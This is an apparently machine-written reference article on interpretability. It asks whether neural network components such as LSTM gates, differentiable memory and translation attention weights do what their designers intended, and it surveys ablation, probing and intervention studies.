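# When a neural network component does not do what its designers meant it to do

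## What a component is meant to do, and how that is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as its translation, through a series of intermediate steps. The output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Designers usually name the intermediate parts after their intended jobs. A "forget gate" should erase stored information, an "attention weight" should mark how relevant one word is to another, an "expert" should handle one sort of input, and a "scratchpad" should hold the working behind an answer. After training, any of these parts can end up doing something else or nothing useful. This matters most to people who treat the part as evidence. For example, an auditor who reads a model's scratchpad to learn why it acted is assuming that the scratchpad contributed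 to the action.

A *component* here is any part of a model, or of the software around it, that designers can identify, such as a gate, an attention weight, a scratchpad, or a log of tool calls.

### Why the names do not enter training

In the simplest design the steps run in a chain. artint.info's *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, writes such a network as f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))), where each function is a layer, fₙ is the output layer and the rest are hidden layers. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the difference. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described how to compute those nudges for hidden layers too. They measured the error as

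E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual value of an output unit, d is the desired value, and the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. Hidden units do not appear in it. Their desired states "are not specified by the task", and their weights change only because changing them would alter the output. The name for this arrangement here is *end-task training*.

Training can still produce units with recognizable meanings. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, to answer questions such as who Colin's aunts are. Among the six hidden units that received the people's names, one came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four facts held back from training. But the researchers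 found these meanings afterwards, by looking at the weights. If they had labelled the six units in advance, nothing in the error E would have required the "generation" unit to encode generation.

A much smaller network shows what happens when someone does write the labels first. Suppose it computes y = b·a·x to predict the number of eggs y from the number of boxes x, and every box holds six eggs. The designer pictures each box as two trays of three eggs, so a should be 2, b should be 3, and the intermediate value h = a·x should be the number of trays. For a single example the error is ½x²(ab − 6)², which is zero whenever ab = 6. The intended pair satisfies this, but so do a = 1, b = 6, where h counts boxes, and a = −2, b = −3, where h is the number of trays with the wrong sign. More egg data cannot be used to tell these pairs apart, because their outputs agree for every x.

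The starting values of a and b determine which solution training reaches. If the training steps are small enough, a² − b² keeps its initial value, so only a start with a² − b² = −5 can end at 2 and 3. A start near zero, as is usual, ends close to a = b = √6, about 2.45 (or both negative), and h then doesn't count anything we have a name for. A penalty on large weights also leads to this solution, because a² + b² is 12 there and 13 at the designer's solution.

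Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case, in which a and b are matrices. Multiplying a by any invertible matrix Q and b by Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. They could therefore choose weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while the hidden values, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. When they required the weights to be as small as possible, Q could only be a rotation or reflection.

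Larger networks may be less arbitrary than the elephant suggests. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that in a broad class of models, including the transformers behind present language models, the hidden layers of separately trained copies nearly agree up to a rigid transformation, given a mild condition on the later layers. This gives some support for comparing two training runs. It gives less support for labelling individual coordinates, because a rotation mixes them, and a meaning that both runs share may not be in the coordinate the designers labelled.

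The direct remedy is *intermediate supervision*, which means also scoring the component's own value. Adding the term ½(ax − 2x)² to the egg network's error forces a = 2. However, somebody has to supply the tray count for the training examples, and for most components nobody has the correct values.

### What counts as evidence of intent

A component's *intended meaning* is what its designers, or the people who interpret it, said its values would represent. Evidence of intent comes in three grades. The best is a statement by the designers that a particular value will represent a particular thing, which is specific enough to be tested and found false.

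A name or a diagram is weaker evidence of what a component is meant to do, because its designers may not have meant it literally. The boxes in a neural module network, for instance, are named after the operations they should perform, but such a name can be a specification, a hope or a convenience. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this kind of naming in 1976, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", and should call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) found the same habit in papers on "thought vectors" and a "consciousness prior", terms that imply a claim about human cognition without arguing for it. It also acknowledged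 that such terms, properly qualified, can record where an idea came from.

The weakest kind of claim about a component's purpose is an assumption made by later readers. For example, users may treat a number as a measure of importance though the designers never said it was one. If a test suggests that it isn't, that counts against the users' interpretation but doesn't show that the component failed to do what its designers intended.

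A component's *learned function* is what it contributes to the output after training, as shown by experiment. A *departure* is a tested case in which the learned function differs from the intended meaning.

### Four kinds of departure

The categories below are this reference's own. A component is *inert* if changing its value does not change the output. It is *bypassed* if the information it should carry reaches the output by another route. Suppose the egg network also has a direct connection from x, so that y = b·h + c·x, and h is the correct tray count. With b = 0 and c = 6, the tray count does not affect the answer. With b = 1 and c = 4, it supplies a third of the answer. A complete bypass leaves the component inert, so the two categories overlap. Bypasses are easy in transformers because each layer adds its result to a running vector, the *residual stream*, which all later layers read,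 so information can pass around any single layer.

A component can also be *put to another use*, which means it affects the output but its values stand for something other than the label, as when h counts boxes. The *softmax* can cause this. It turns a list of scores z into positive shares that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. Attention weights come from a softmax, so they must add up to 1 even when no word is relevant. This constraint is connected to the attention sinks found in language models.

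Lastly, a component may *carry extra information* on top of its intended content. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives the bare construction: append any quantity q(x) to a hidden representation and let the next layer disregard it. Every prediction stays the same, yet an observer can now read q from the representation. In practice later layers may use the addition as well, and then a value that looks like a tray count also steers the output by some other means. The *hidden state* of a recurrent network is an obvious place for this. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector from step to step, and whatever it retains about the past has to fit into that vector, whatever the designers called its parts. (In other networks "hidden state" just means the values in a hidden layer.)

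A component may not do what its designer intended because the designer drew its boundary in the wrong place. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude that networks do not divide naturally along architectural lines. Single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that move information between positions in a transformer) respond to several unrelated things, and one function may be spread over several layers.

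### The tests, from weakest to strongest

Five versions of the egg network show how the tests differ. All five output 30 for five boxes. If h represents the number of trays, setting it to 9 should give 27 eggs.

| Network | h for 5 boxes | Correlation of h with tray count | h equals tray count | Output with h set to 0 | Output with h set to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended: h = 2x, y = 3h | 10 | +1 | yes | 0 | 27 |
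| Counts boxes: h = x, y = 6h | 5 | +1 | no | 0 | 54 |
| Wrong sign: h = −2x, y = −3h | −10 | −1 | no | 0 | −27 |
| Full bypass: h = 2x, y = 6x | 10 | +1 | yes | 30 | 30 |
| Partial bypass: h = 2x, y = h + 4x | 10 | +1 | yes | 20 | 29 |

*Inspecting values* is the test that takes the least work. It can refute a claim, since a gate that is always fully open is not selecting anything, but it confirms very little. A common method is to collect the inputs on which a component is most active and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues report that this yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's hidden space. When people interpreted directions in BERT, an early transformer language model, the meanings they assigned varied greatly depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

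*Correlating* the values with another measure shows that the component holds some information. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from the hidden values. A probe would detect the tray count in all five egg networks, including the one that doesn't use it. Sevetlidis's appended quantity is a general version of the same problem.

*Comparison with human labels* tests whether the component agrees with what people would have marked. It catches the box counter and the wrong sign but misses both bypasses, because agreement shows that a component is plausible without establishing its *faithfulness*, the degree to which a readable signal reflects what produced the output. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform, where a person might carry digits.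 Labels for the carrying steps would have marked every step wrong even though the calculation was correct.

All three are observational. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks such evidence lowest, below *interventions*, in which the experimenter changes a value and watches the output. It also criticises papers for often drawing causal conclusions from observational evidence.

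The simplest intervention is to remove or permute a component. The experimenter sets its value to zero or to its average, or shuffles the value between examples. If the output changes, it depended on the component somehow. The test is more informative when it damages one ability and spares another. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a recurrent network to add two separate pairs of numbers, then found and deleted the weights it needed for one pair. Accuracy fell to 2% on that pair and stayed at 100% on the other. The network had learned addition twice, where a designer might have expected a single shared adder.

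Removal does not show what a value means, because setting h to zero gives zero eggs in the intended network, the box counter and the wrong-sign network. It can also raise false alarms, since an unnatural value may push a network outside the range of states that occurred in training, and the output then changes because the experimenter broke something. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists other choices that affect the result and that papers often leave unstated, including the replacement value and the measure of damage.

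A null result, in which removing a component has little or no effect, is the easiest to misread. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model recalling facts increased the effect of another attention layer, which made up part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across ordinary training text when single attention heads were removed, though it was partial and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on in such cases. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for the right answer and a later neuron, reacting to it, subtracts 4. Deleting the first neuron removes both the 10 and the subtraction it triggered, so the score drops by only 6. In four models that judged statements true or false, they examined 81 later directions (neurons or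 similar small units). Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly to the main signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. It is less certain whether this explains self-repair on other tasks. In a well-studied circuit of the older model GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads fitted the explanation.

On either account, an unchanged output shows that the network can produce that output without the component under that particular replacement, but the component may still have contributed in the intact network. This finding is enough for some purposes, such as determining only whether the network needed the component to produce the answer.

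*Editing* is the strictest of the five. The experimenter replaces the component's value with a specific other one and predicts a specific new output. The usual version is the interchange intervention, which *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) defines as replacing the value with the one the component would have had on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which supplies the formal theory, credits the operation to Geiger and colleagues. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) reports the kind of result needed to pass. Swapping the internal codes for two objects caused the prediction errors expected if the network had been shown the other object.

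A network can produce correct outputs and still fail the test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computed logical AND correctly but matched the predictions of its intended structure on only 81.25% of swaps. One training update, using a loss computed on the swaps, raised this to 100%.

Even a successful edit can mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed behaviour through a dormant pathway that does not normally carry the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that experimenters should also test the pathway that normally does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness. They trained a network with two hidden layers of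 three units each to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and searched every group of neurons for a match with two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, each in several places. Much of that trouble comes from the freedom to search. When designers have named the component and its meaning before the test, the experimenter has one place to look and one prediction to check, so a lucky pass is less likely and a failure counts directly against the designers' claim.

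## Gates and external memories in recurrent networks, from 1997

The first recurrent networks retained little over long sequences. Training sends the error backwards through the sequence, and each step multiplies it by a factor that depends on the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, calculated that with ordinary sigmoid units the error tends to vanish when the weights are below 4 in absolute value. Their remedy, the LSTM, is built around a *memory cell*, a unit connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1, so that a stored value and its error signal both pass from step to step unchanged.

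A bare cell of this kind is hard to train. The same incoming weight has to let some inputs in and keep others out, and the same outgoing weight has to release the stored value at some moments and hold it back at others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added two *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through them. The input gate is meant to protect the stored value from irrelevant inputs, and the output gate is meant to protect other units from stored values that are irrelevant at the moment. This is the best grade of evidence about what the designers intended. They also wrote that one of the two gate types might be enough.

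The forget gate came three years later. As van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) recount in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, Gers and colleagues added it in 2000 because a cell with no means of discarding anything could grow without limit. The standard LSTM since then computes

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

where c is the cell's value and g is the *candidate*, a new value between −1 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value survives (so, despite its name, a forget gate near 1 means remembering). The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state h, which the rest of the network reads. Each gate is a sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, applied to a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. Karpathy, Johnson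 and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, explain that people think of the gates as binary switches, and that the smooth sigmoid is there only so that training can compute its adjustments.

### Why a gate value is hard to read

Forget gates that look open on a plot can retain very different amounts of a value. After 100 steps, a gate held at 0.99 keeps about 37% of the value (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while one held at 0.9 keeps about 0.003%.

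The input gate is ambiguous in another way, because it acts only through its product with the candidate. The cell gains 0.4 when i = 0.5 and g = 0.8, and also when i = 1 and g = 0.4. The network may therefore store a word in full even when the input gate is half closed. The gate sets only the maximum change, so at i = 0.5 the cell can gain or lose at most 0.5.

The network also doesn't need the forget gate to forget. If a cell holds 0.8 and the forget and input gates are fully open, a candidate of −0.8 brings it to zero. The network can also keep a value when the forget gate is closed. The closed gate wipes the cell, but the previous hidden state still feeds into the candidate, which can write the same value back. In the terms used earlier, the hidden state is a bypass around the cell.

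Many gates also receive only a weak learning signal during training. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) points out that the signal for an early gate travels back through all the later steps, where it may shrink, and that the sigmoid shrinks it further. The slope of a sigmoid at output s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for a gate at 0.5 and about 0.01 for a gate at 0.99. A gate that starts near 0 or 1 may therefore stay there even if that doesn't suit the task, so designers choose the starting values with care. Forget gates commonly start at about 0.73, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby note that a cell with such a gate retains only about 4% of its value after ten steps.

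### Watching gates and removing them, 2015 to 2018

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells could hold values for very long periods, and no forget gate was permanently closed. No output gate was permanently open or closed. These results fit what the gates were designed to do. In the first layer, however, most gates stayed at intermediate values in every model, which the researchers said they struggled to explain.

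The most striking examples from Karpathy and colleagues are cells rather than gates. One cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100 characters. Another started high at each new line and declined with every character, so it tracked line length. Nobody had assigned these functions in advance. The evidence is observational, because Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the quotation cell to test whether the network would then fail to close the quotation.

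In *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) disabled gates in an LSTM and measured how well its memory cells predicted brain activity. The brain images came from eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a scanner. Qian and colleagues trained an LSTM on the other chapters to predict the next word, ran it on the chapter the people had read, and fitted a linear map from its memory cells to the brain images. They then fixed one type of gate at 1 and trained a new network. The match with the brain images fell sharply without a working output gate, but it did not fall, and even seemed to improve, without a working forget gate.

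That result is weaker evidence than it appears. Fixing the forget gate at 1 restores the 1997 design, which never erases what it has stored. The measure may also reward accumulation, since a plain average of the vectors for all the words read so far scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.86 of the intact LSTM's memory. A memory that keeps every word would do well on such a test regardless of how much forgetting contributes to predicting text.

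Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby reached nearly the opposite result. An earlier study by Greff and colleagues, with 5,400 experimental runs, had found the forget gate essential, but had not tried a network with that gate alone. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby built one, called JANET, with the update

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)·gₜ

and no output gate, so that h is simply c. It has half the weights of an LSTM. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time it scored 99.0% against the LSTM's 98.5%, on the same digits with the pixels shuffled 92.5% against 91.0%, and on classifying heartbeats 89.4% against 87.4%. It learned to copy a short sequence after a long delay faster and better than the LSTM. On a fifth task, adding two marked numbers in a long list, the two networks nearly tied.

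JANET's single gate is called a forget gate, but the more of the old value it keeps, the less of the new one it lets in. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby set some of these gates to about 0.9987 before training, which retains 97% of a value over 20 steps, so they supplied much of the long memory themselves through the starting values. They expected the full LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, where every input matters and the network must answer at every step. Their result supports the 1997 remark that one gate type may be enough, at least on tasks like those they tested. It does not show what the other gates do in a full LSTM, because a network trained without a part can learn to manage without it.

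In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) examined the gates of an ordinary LSTM trained to translate German into English. Most forget and input gates took values around 0.5, and the average input gate was sometimes below 0.5 even for important words such as "wrong". Li and colleagues concluded that the values were less meaningful than the design implied, and that the network was failing to take such words in. The first conclusion is fair, but the second doesn't follow, because a larger candidate can make up for a smaller gate, and an average over many cells hides any single cell that took the word in fully.

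To fix this, they added random noise to the weighted sum inside each input and forget gate during training. A gate whose sum is near zero then varies widely at random, while a gate with a large positive or negative sum barely moves, so the network performs better when its gates are close to 0 or 1. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 57.3 to 56.1, and the German–English translation score rose from 31.00 to 31.95. In the sentences they examined, the forget gates now closed mainly at punctuation, function words and clause boundaries, where a person might also expect a reset.

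Training that pushed gate values towards 0 and 1 made the forget gates behave more like their description, but the input gates settled near 1 for almost every word. Li and colleagues read this as the network keeping most of the information in the input. Gates that stay near 1 filter out very little, so if the network ignored any inputs, it must have done so through the candidate or at some later point. Pushing the output gates towards 0 and 1 as well made performance worse, apparently because the network needed their intermediate values.

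### Altering gates in a finished network, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can also change a gate without retraining the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports such a test on a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Replacing the forget gate, the only gate JANET needed, with its average value reduced the rate of solved levels by only 2.66%. When any other gate or the hidden state was replaced in the same way, the network solved no levels. The forget gate mattered only in the channels where the network accumulated evidence for its next move, and the information stored in the cell was irrelevant for most levels. Presumably the hidden state carried what the network needed from earlier steps. Because the gate was replaced with its average, the test shows only how much its variation from moment to moment mattered, and a constant amount of forgetting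 may still have been useful.

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, wanted to estimate how much a new observation should be expected to change the next forecast. They tested whether the LSTM's forget gate tracks this quantity, since a network might clear memory when it predicts that important information is coming. The LSTM's designers had never claimed that the gate would do this. The gate values did not track the quantity when read directly, but a linear probe trained on the whole vector of values did. The gates therefore contained the information, but training the probe required the correct answers, and anyone who has those answers has less need of the gate.

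The most thorough intervention on learned gates comes from outside recurrent networks. In *Architecture—Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Niu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to satisfy the equations of a physical system. At every layer, two small encoders turn the coordinates of a point into features, and a gate for each feature sets the mix of the two, as shares that add up to 1. After training, Niu and colleagues changed only the gates. They made the two shares equal, replaced each gate with its average over inputs, shuffled gate values between inputs, and swapped the two encoders' shares. Each of these changes increased the error in all five runs on all three problems. On Burgers' equation, a model of fluid motion, the increase reached between a hundredfold and a thousandfold.

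Shuffling is the most informative of the four because it keeps every gate value the network produced and breaks only the link between each value and its input. The network clearly depended on that link, but Niu and colleagues had given neither encoder a role, so there was no intended meaning to check the gates against.

The same study also shows that removing a gate before training can have a very different effect from removing it afterwards. A network trained from scratch with equal shares had less than a sixth of the full network's weights and about three and a half times its error on Burgers' equation. Forcing equal shares on a finished network did far more damage. Neither result measures the gate's importance in general. The 2016 and 2018 experiments retrained their networks after removing gates, so they could easily have missed a strong dependence on those gates in the original LSTMs.

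### Reading from and writing to an external memory

An LSTM's memory is a vector whose size is tied to the size of the network. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced the Neural Turing Machine in 2014, and Graves and a larger group published the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) in 2016. Both add a separate table of memory cells, each of which is a row of numbers. A *controller*, often an LSTM, selects where to read and write, much as a processor uses a computer's memory.

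An ordinary computer picks one address. Training by small adjustments needs something smoother, so the controller spreads each operation over all addresses using shares w that add up to 1 (or to less than 1, if a gate weakens a write). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, give the two operations of the Neural Turing Machine. A read returns the weighted sum of the cells,

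r = Σ w[i]·M[i]

and a write partly erases each cell and then adds to it,

M[i] ← M[i]·(1 − w[i]·e) + w[i]·a

where e says which entries to erase and a is the new content. If all the weight is on one address, this is ordinary reading and writing. If it isn't, the result may correspond to nothing in memory, or may only seem to. Suppose three cells hold 1, 5 and 9. A read with equal shares returns 5, exactly what a clean read of the second cell would return.

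The controller finds addresses mainly by *content-based lookup*. It produces a key, compares it with every cell by cosine similarity (which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction), multiplies the scores by a strength β, and turns them into shares with a softmax. The DNC adds temporal links, which record the order of writing so that the controller can step forwards or backwards through what it stored, and usage counters, which mark which cells are free for new content.

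Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, found three faults in how these parts work. The first is in the lookup. A key usually specifies part of a cell, such as a tag marking the start of a sequence, to retrieve the rest. But the cosine divides by the length of the whole cell, so the unknown data lowers the score. Suppose one cell out of 16 has the tag, with a value of 1, next to eight data entries that are also 1. A key containing only the tag scores 1/3 on that cell and 0 on the others, and with β = 10 the right cell gets 65% of the read. With 24 data entries, its share falls to 33%. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask that hides the unknown entries of both key and cell before the comparison, which in this example raises the share to about 99.9%. When they trained the network to retrieve either half of a stored item from the other,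 the mask switched with the direction of the query, as intended.

The second fault is that when the DNC freed a cell, it lowered the cell's usage counter but left the contents in place, where a lookup could still find them. In a task that requires storing and repeating one sequence after another, a search for the current starting tag could match an old one equally well. The fix is to wipe the contents when the counter drops. The original DNC failed once there were many sequences, while a version with wiping and sharper links solved the task without error. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that the original handled short versions by using a different key for each repetition, but they could not confirm this because the keys are not readable.

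The third fault is that temporal links blur. When a write is spread over several cells, the links record its order imprecisely, and each further step through them blurs it more. If every step put 90% of the weight on the right cell, ten steps would leave about 35% there. The fix is to raise the weights to a power and rescale them to add up to 1. With a power of 3, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become roughly 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03.

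These faults came from the designers' equations, not from training. When the links were blurred, the controller hardly used them and instead found each item by content, which worked better, perhaps with a learned counter as the key. After the repair sharpened the links, the controller used them for every block of the sequence. A network can thus leave a component unused because it works poorly, and use it as intended once it is repaired.

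The repairs also helped on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks about short stories. Masking and wiping together lowered the mean error from 16.9% to 9.5%. Adding the sharper links raised it to 11.0%, which Csordás and Schmidhuber think is because the stories rarely require stepping through words in the order they were written to memory. Masking seems to have mattered most, since wiping and sharpening without it lowered the error only to 15.3%.

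On simpler problems, networks can use such a memory much as a programmer would. Wang and colleagues gave the same LSTM controller either a Neural Turing Machine's memory, which they call a tape, or a stack, where the most recent item comes off first. They trained both networks to reverse sequences of up to five items, and both still succeeded when tested on sequences of up to ten. The tape network appeared to write items into successive cells and then read them in the opposite order, while the stack network pushed each item and then popped them all. On arithmetic expressions, only the stack network stayed accurate beyond the training length. It removed about three items whenever a plus or minus sign arrived, which is where one term ends and its intermediate results are no longer needed. The controller's gate values also peaked at these signs.

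To check these strategies, Wang and colleagues labelled each cell's contents with what the cell should hold under the supposed strategy, then looked for clusters. The contents formed clean clusters when the guessed strategy was correct and a jumble when it was wrong. This establishes what the cells contained, but nobody overwrote a cell to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The evidence that the answer came from the cells is therefore the reading pattern and the success with longer inputs.

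### Which meanings held

Each of these names accurately describes a local operation. A forget gate at 0.2 removes 80% of its cell's value, and a read share of 0.2 returns a fifth of a memory cell's contents, because the equations fix this before training starts. The names can mislead when they are taken to mean that the network as a whole has forgotten something, ignored a word or recalled an item.

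The forget gate matched its description fairly well in long-lived cells and at clause boundaries, but poorly in the Sokoban network, where the memory it controlled hardly mattered. The input gate has the weakest record as a filter of irrelevant words. The output gate tends to adjust how much of a cell's content gets through, rather than switching it fully on or off as people imagine. External memory came closest to its description on short algorithmic tasks with sharply focused addresses. In the differentiable neural computer (DNC), the links and the freeing of memory cells worked as described only after they were fixed.

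## Attention weights as word alignments and as explanations, from 2014

Early neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Long sentences came out badly, because one vector of fixed size had to hold everything in them. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every position in the source sentence and mixed these vectors afresh for each translated word. This mixing step is *attention*. For translated word i it computes

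cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·vⱼ

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Here vⱼ is the *value vector* at source position j, eᵢⱼ is a score for how well position j suits word i, and the *attention weight* αᵢⱼ is the share of position j in the mixture cᵢ. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source words give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the 2014 design, the value vector is the encoder's hidden state, and a small network computes the score from that state and the decoder's previous state. A transformer multiplies each hidden vector by separate matrices to produce a value and a *key*. The score is the product of the key and a *query* from the position receiving the mixture, divided by a constant.

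Attention helped a great deal. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the new system scored 26.8 on English–French translation, against 17.8 for the same kind of system without attention. (The measure is BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.)

Bahdanau and colleagues described the attention weight αᵢⱼ in two ways. They called it the probability that translated word i came from source word j, which makes it an alignment. They also wrote that it reflects the importance of the hidden state at j for producing word i. The two can differ because each hidden state holds information about the whole sentence, though mostly about the words near j. A weight of 0.9 on the position of "man" therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the information came from that word.

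Their evidence for alignment was a set of plots for four sentences. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weights correctly matched the French words to the English words in reverse order. For "l'" in "l'homme", the weight was split between "the" and "man". A strict alignment would link "l'" to "the" alone, but the form of the French article depends on the noun, so the looser pattern is more useful for translating. But Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, points out that one plot links "said" to the French full stop about as strongly as to "dit", its translation.

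### Checking the weights against word alignments

Word alignment, the task of pairing each word of a translation with the source words it translates, is older than attention. Statistical translation systems depended on it, and researchers still use two of their tools, GIZA++ and fast-align, for comparison. Both learn from sentences paired with their translations, without people marking which words correspond.

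Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, ran the word-alignment tool fast-align on the input and output of finished translation systems in six directions. They counted how often the source word with the largest attention weight was the one fast-align had picked. The two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In their printed example, every weight appeared to be off by one position, yet the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation and had seen equally large divergences with other training data.

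Such an offset is possible because each hidden state also describes the neighbouring words. If training has adapted the encoder and decoder to each other, the decoder can get a word's content from an adjacent position. The attention weight then affects the output, but it is labelled with a different word from the one whose content the decoder is using.

The agreement in the other five directions may be better than it looks, because fast-align makes mistakes too. The usual measure is the *alignment error rate*,

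AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where A is the set of links a tool proposes, S the links a human annotator is sure of, and P the links the annotator considers possible. If a tool proposes ten links, the annotator draws ten sure ones, and eight coincide, the error rate is 20%. Li lists 27.0% for fast-align on German–English and 18.7% for GIZA++.

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared attention with human-drawn word alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. On average, 54% of the attention weight fell on the aligned words. The share was 73% when the network was producing a number, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". Koehn and Knowles had found only 16% in the same translation direction. Koehn and Knowles's reference alignments came from a program, but that is unlikely to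 explain such a large gap, so the misalignment probably comes from particular trained systems rather than the language pair.

Ghader and Monz then asked whether attention to words other than the aligned one was a fault. Attention for verbs departed from the human alignments almost twice as much as attention for nouns, but the network predicted verbs more accurately. When the network produced a verb, 16% of the attention outside the aligned word went to adverbs (including negation) and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. They concluded that translating a verb requires this context. That is plausible, since a verb's form depends on its subject, but the evidence is correlational. Nobody tested whether verb predictions got worse when attention to the subjects was removed. Another 14% of that outside attention went to punctuation, which is harder to justify as necessary context.

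It isn't obvious which of a transformer's attention weights to check for word alignments. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) examined a decoder with six layers of eight attention heads, so each translated word had 48 sets of weights over the source sentence. They averaged the heads within each layer. On German–English, the alignment error rate was 90% or more in the lowest three layers, 56.3% in the top layer and 32.6% in the fifth, although no designer had assigned alignment to the fifth layer. Some of the error in the lower layers may come from scoring them against the wrong word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) note in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* that early layers tend to align the word the decoder has just received, and later layers the word it is about to produce.

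Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that, in the best layer, about 61% of the errors involved source positions that carry almost no content, namely the final full stop and the end-of-sentence marker. The value vectors at these positions were close to zero, so even a large weight added almost nothing to the decoder's state. The decoder then had to rely on the words it had already written. In one example, it produced "gentlemen" after "ladies and", where the German source is hardly needed. Adding random noise to the already translated words strongly affected the probability of "gentlemen". Across the test set, nearly half of adpositions (words like "by" and "for") had most of their weight on the full stop and end marker, compared with 7% of numbers.

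On this account, the weights fail as alignments but show how much the decoder draws on the source sentence for each prediction. Reading them this way also requires the lengths of the value vectors, because a heat map of the weights alone would make the full stop look like the most important word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the pattern and the measured contributions occur together. They did not force the weight back onto content words in a running model to see what would change.

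### Guided alignment

Some systems relied on attention weights as alignments in everyday use. The system in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Matusov and colleagues, 2016) translated product titles from online sales, which are full of brand names and codes. It replaced numbers and product specifications with placeholders, then used the attention weights to decide which original text to put back where. A misplaced weight could therefore put the wrong specification into the translation.

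The weights were also least reliable in such titles. The system computes the weights for a word before it has chosen the word, so they depend on what came before, and a placeholder or an unknown word gives little to go on. The repair was to align the training sentences with GIZA++ and add a penalty for disagreement,

G = −(1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·log αᵢⱼ

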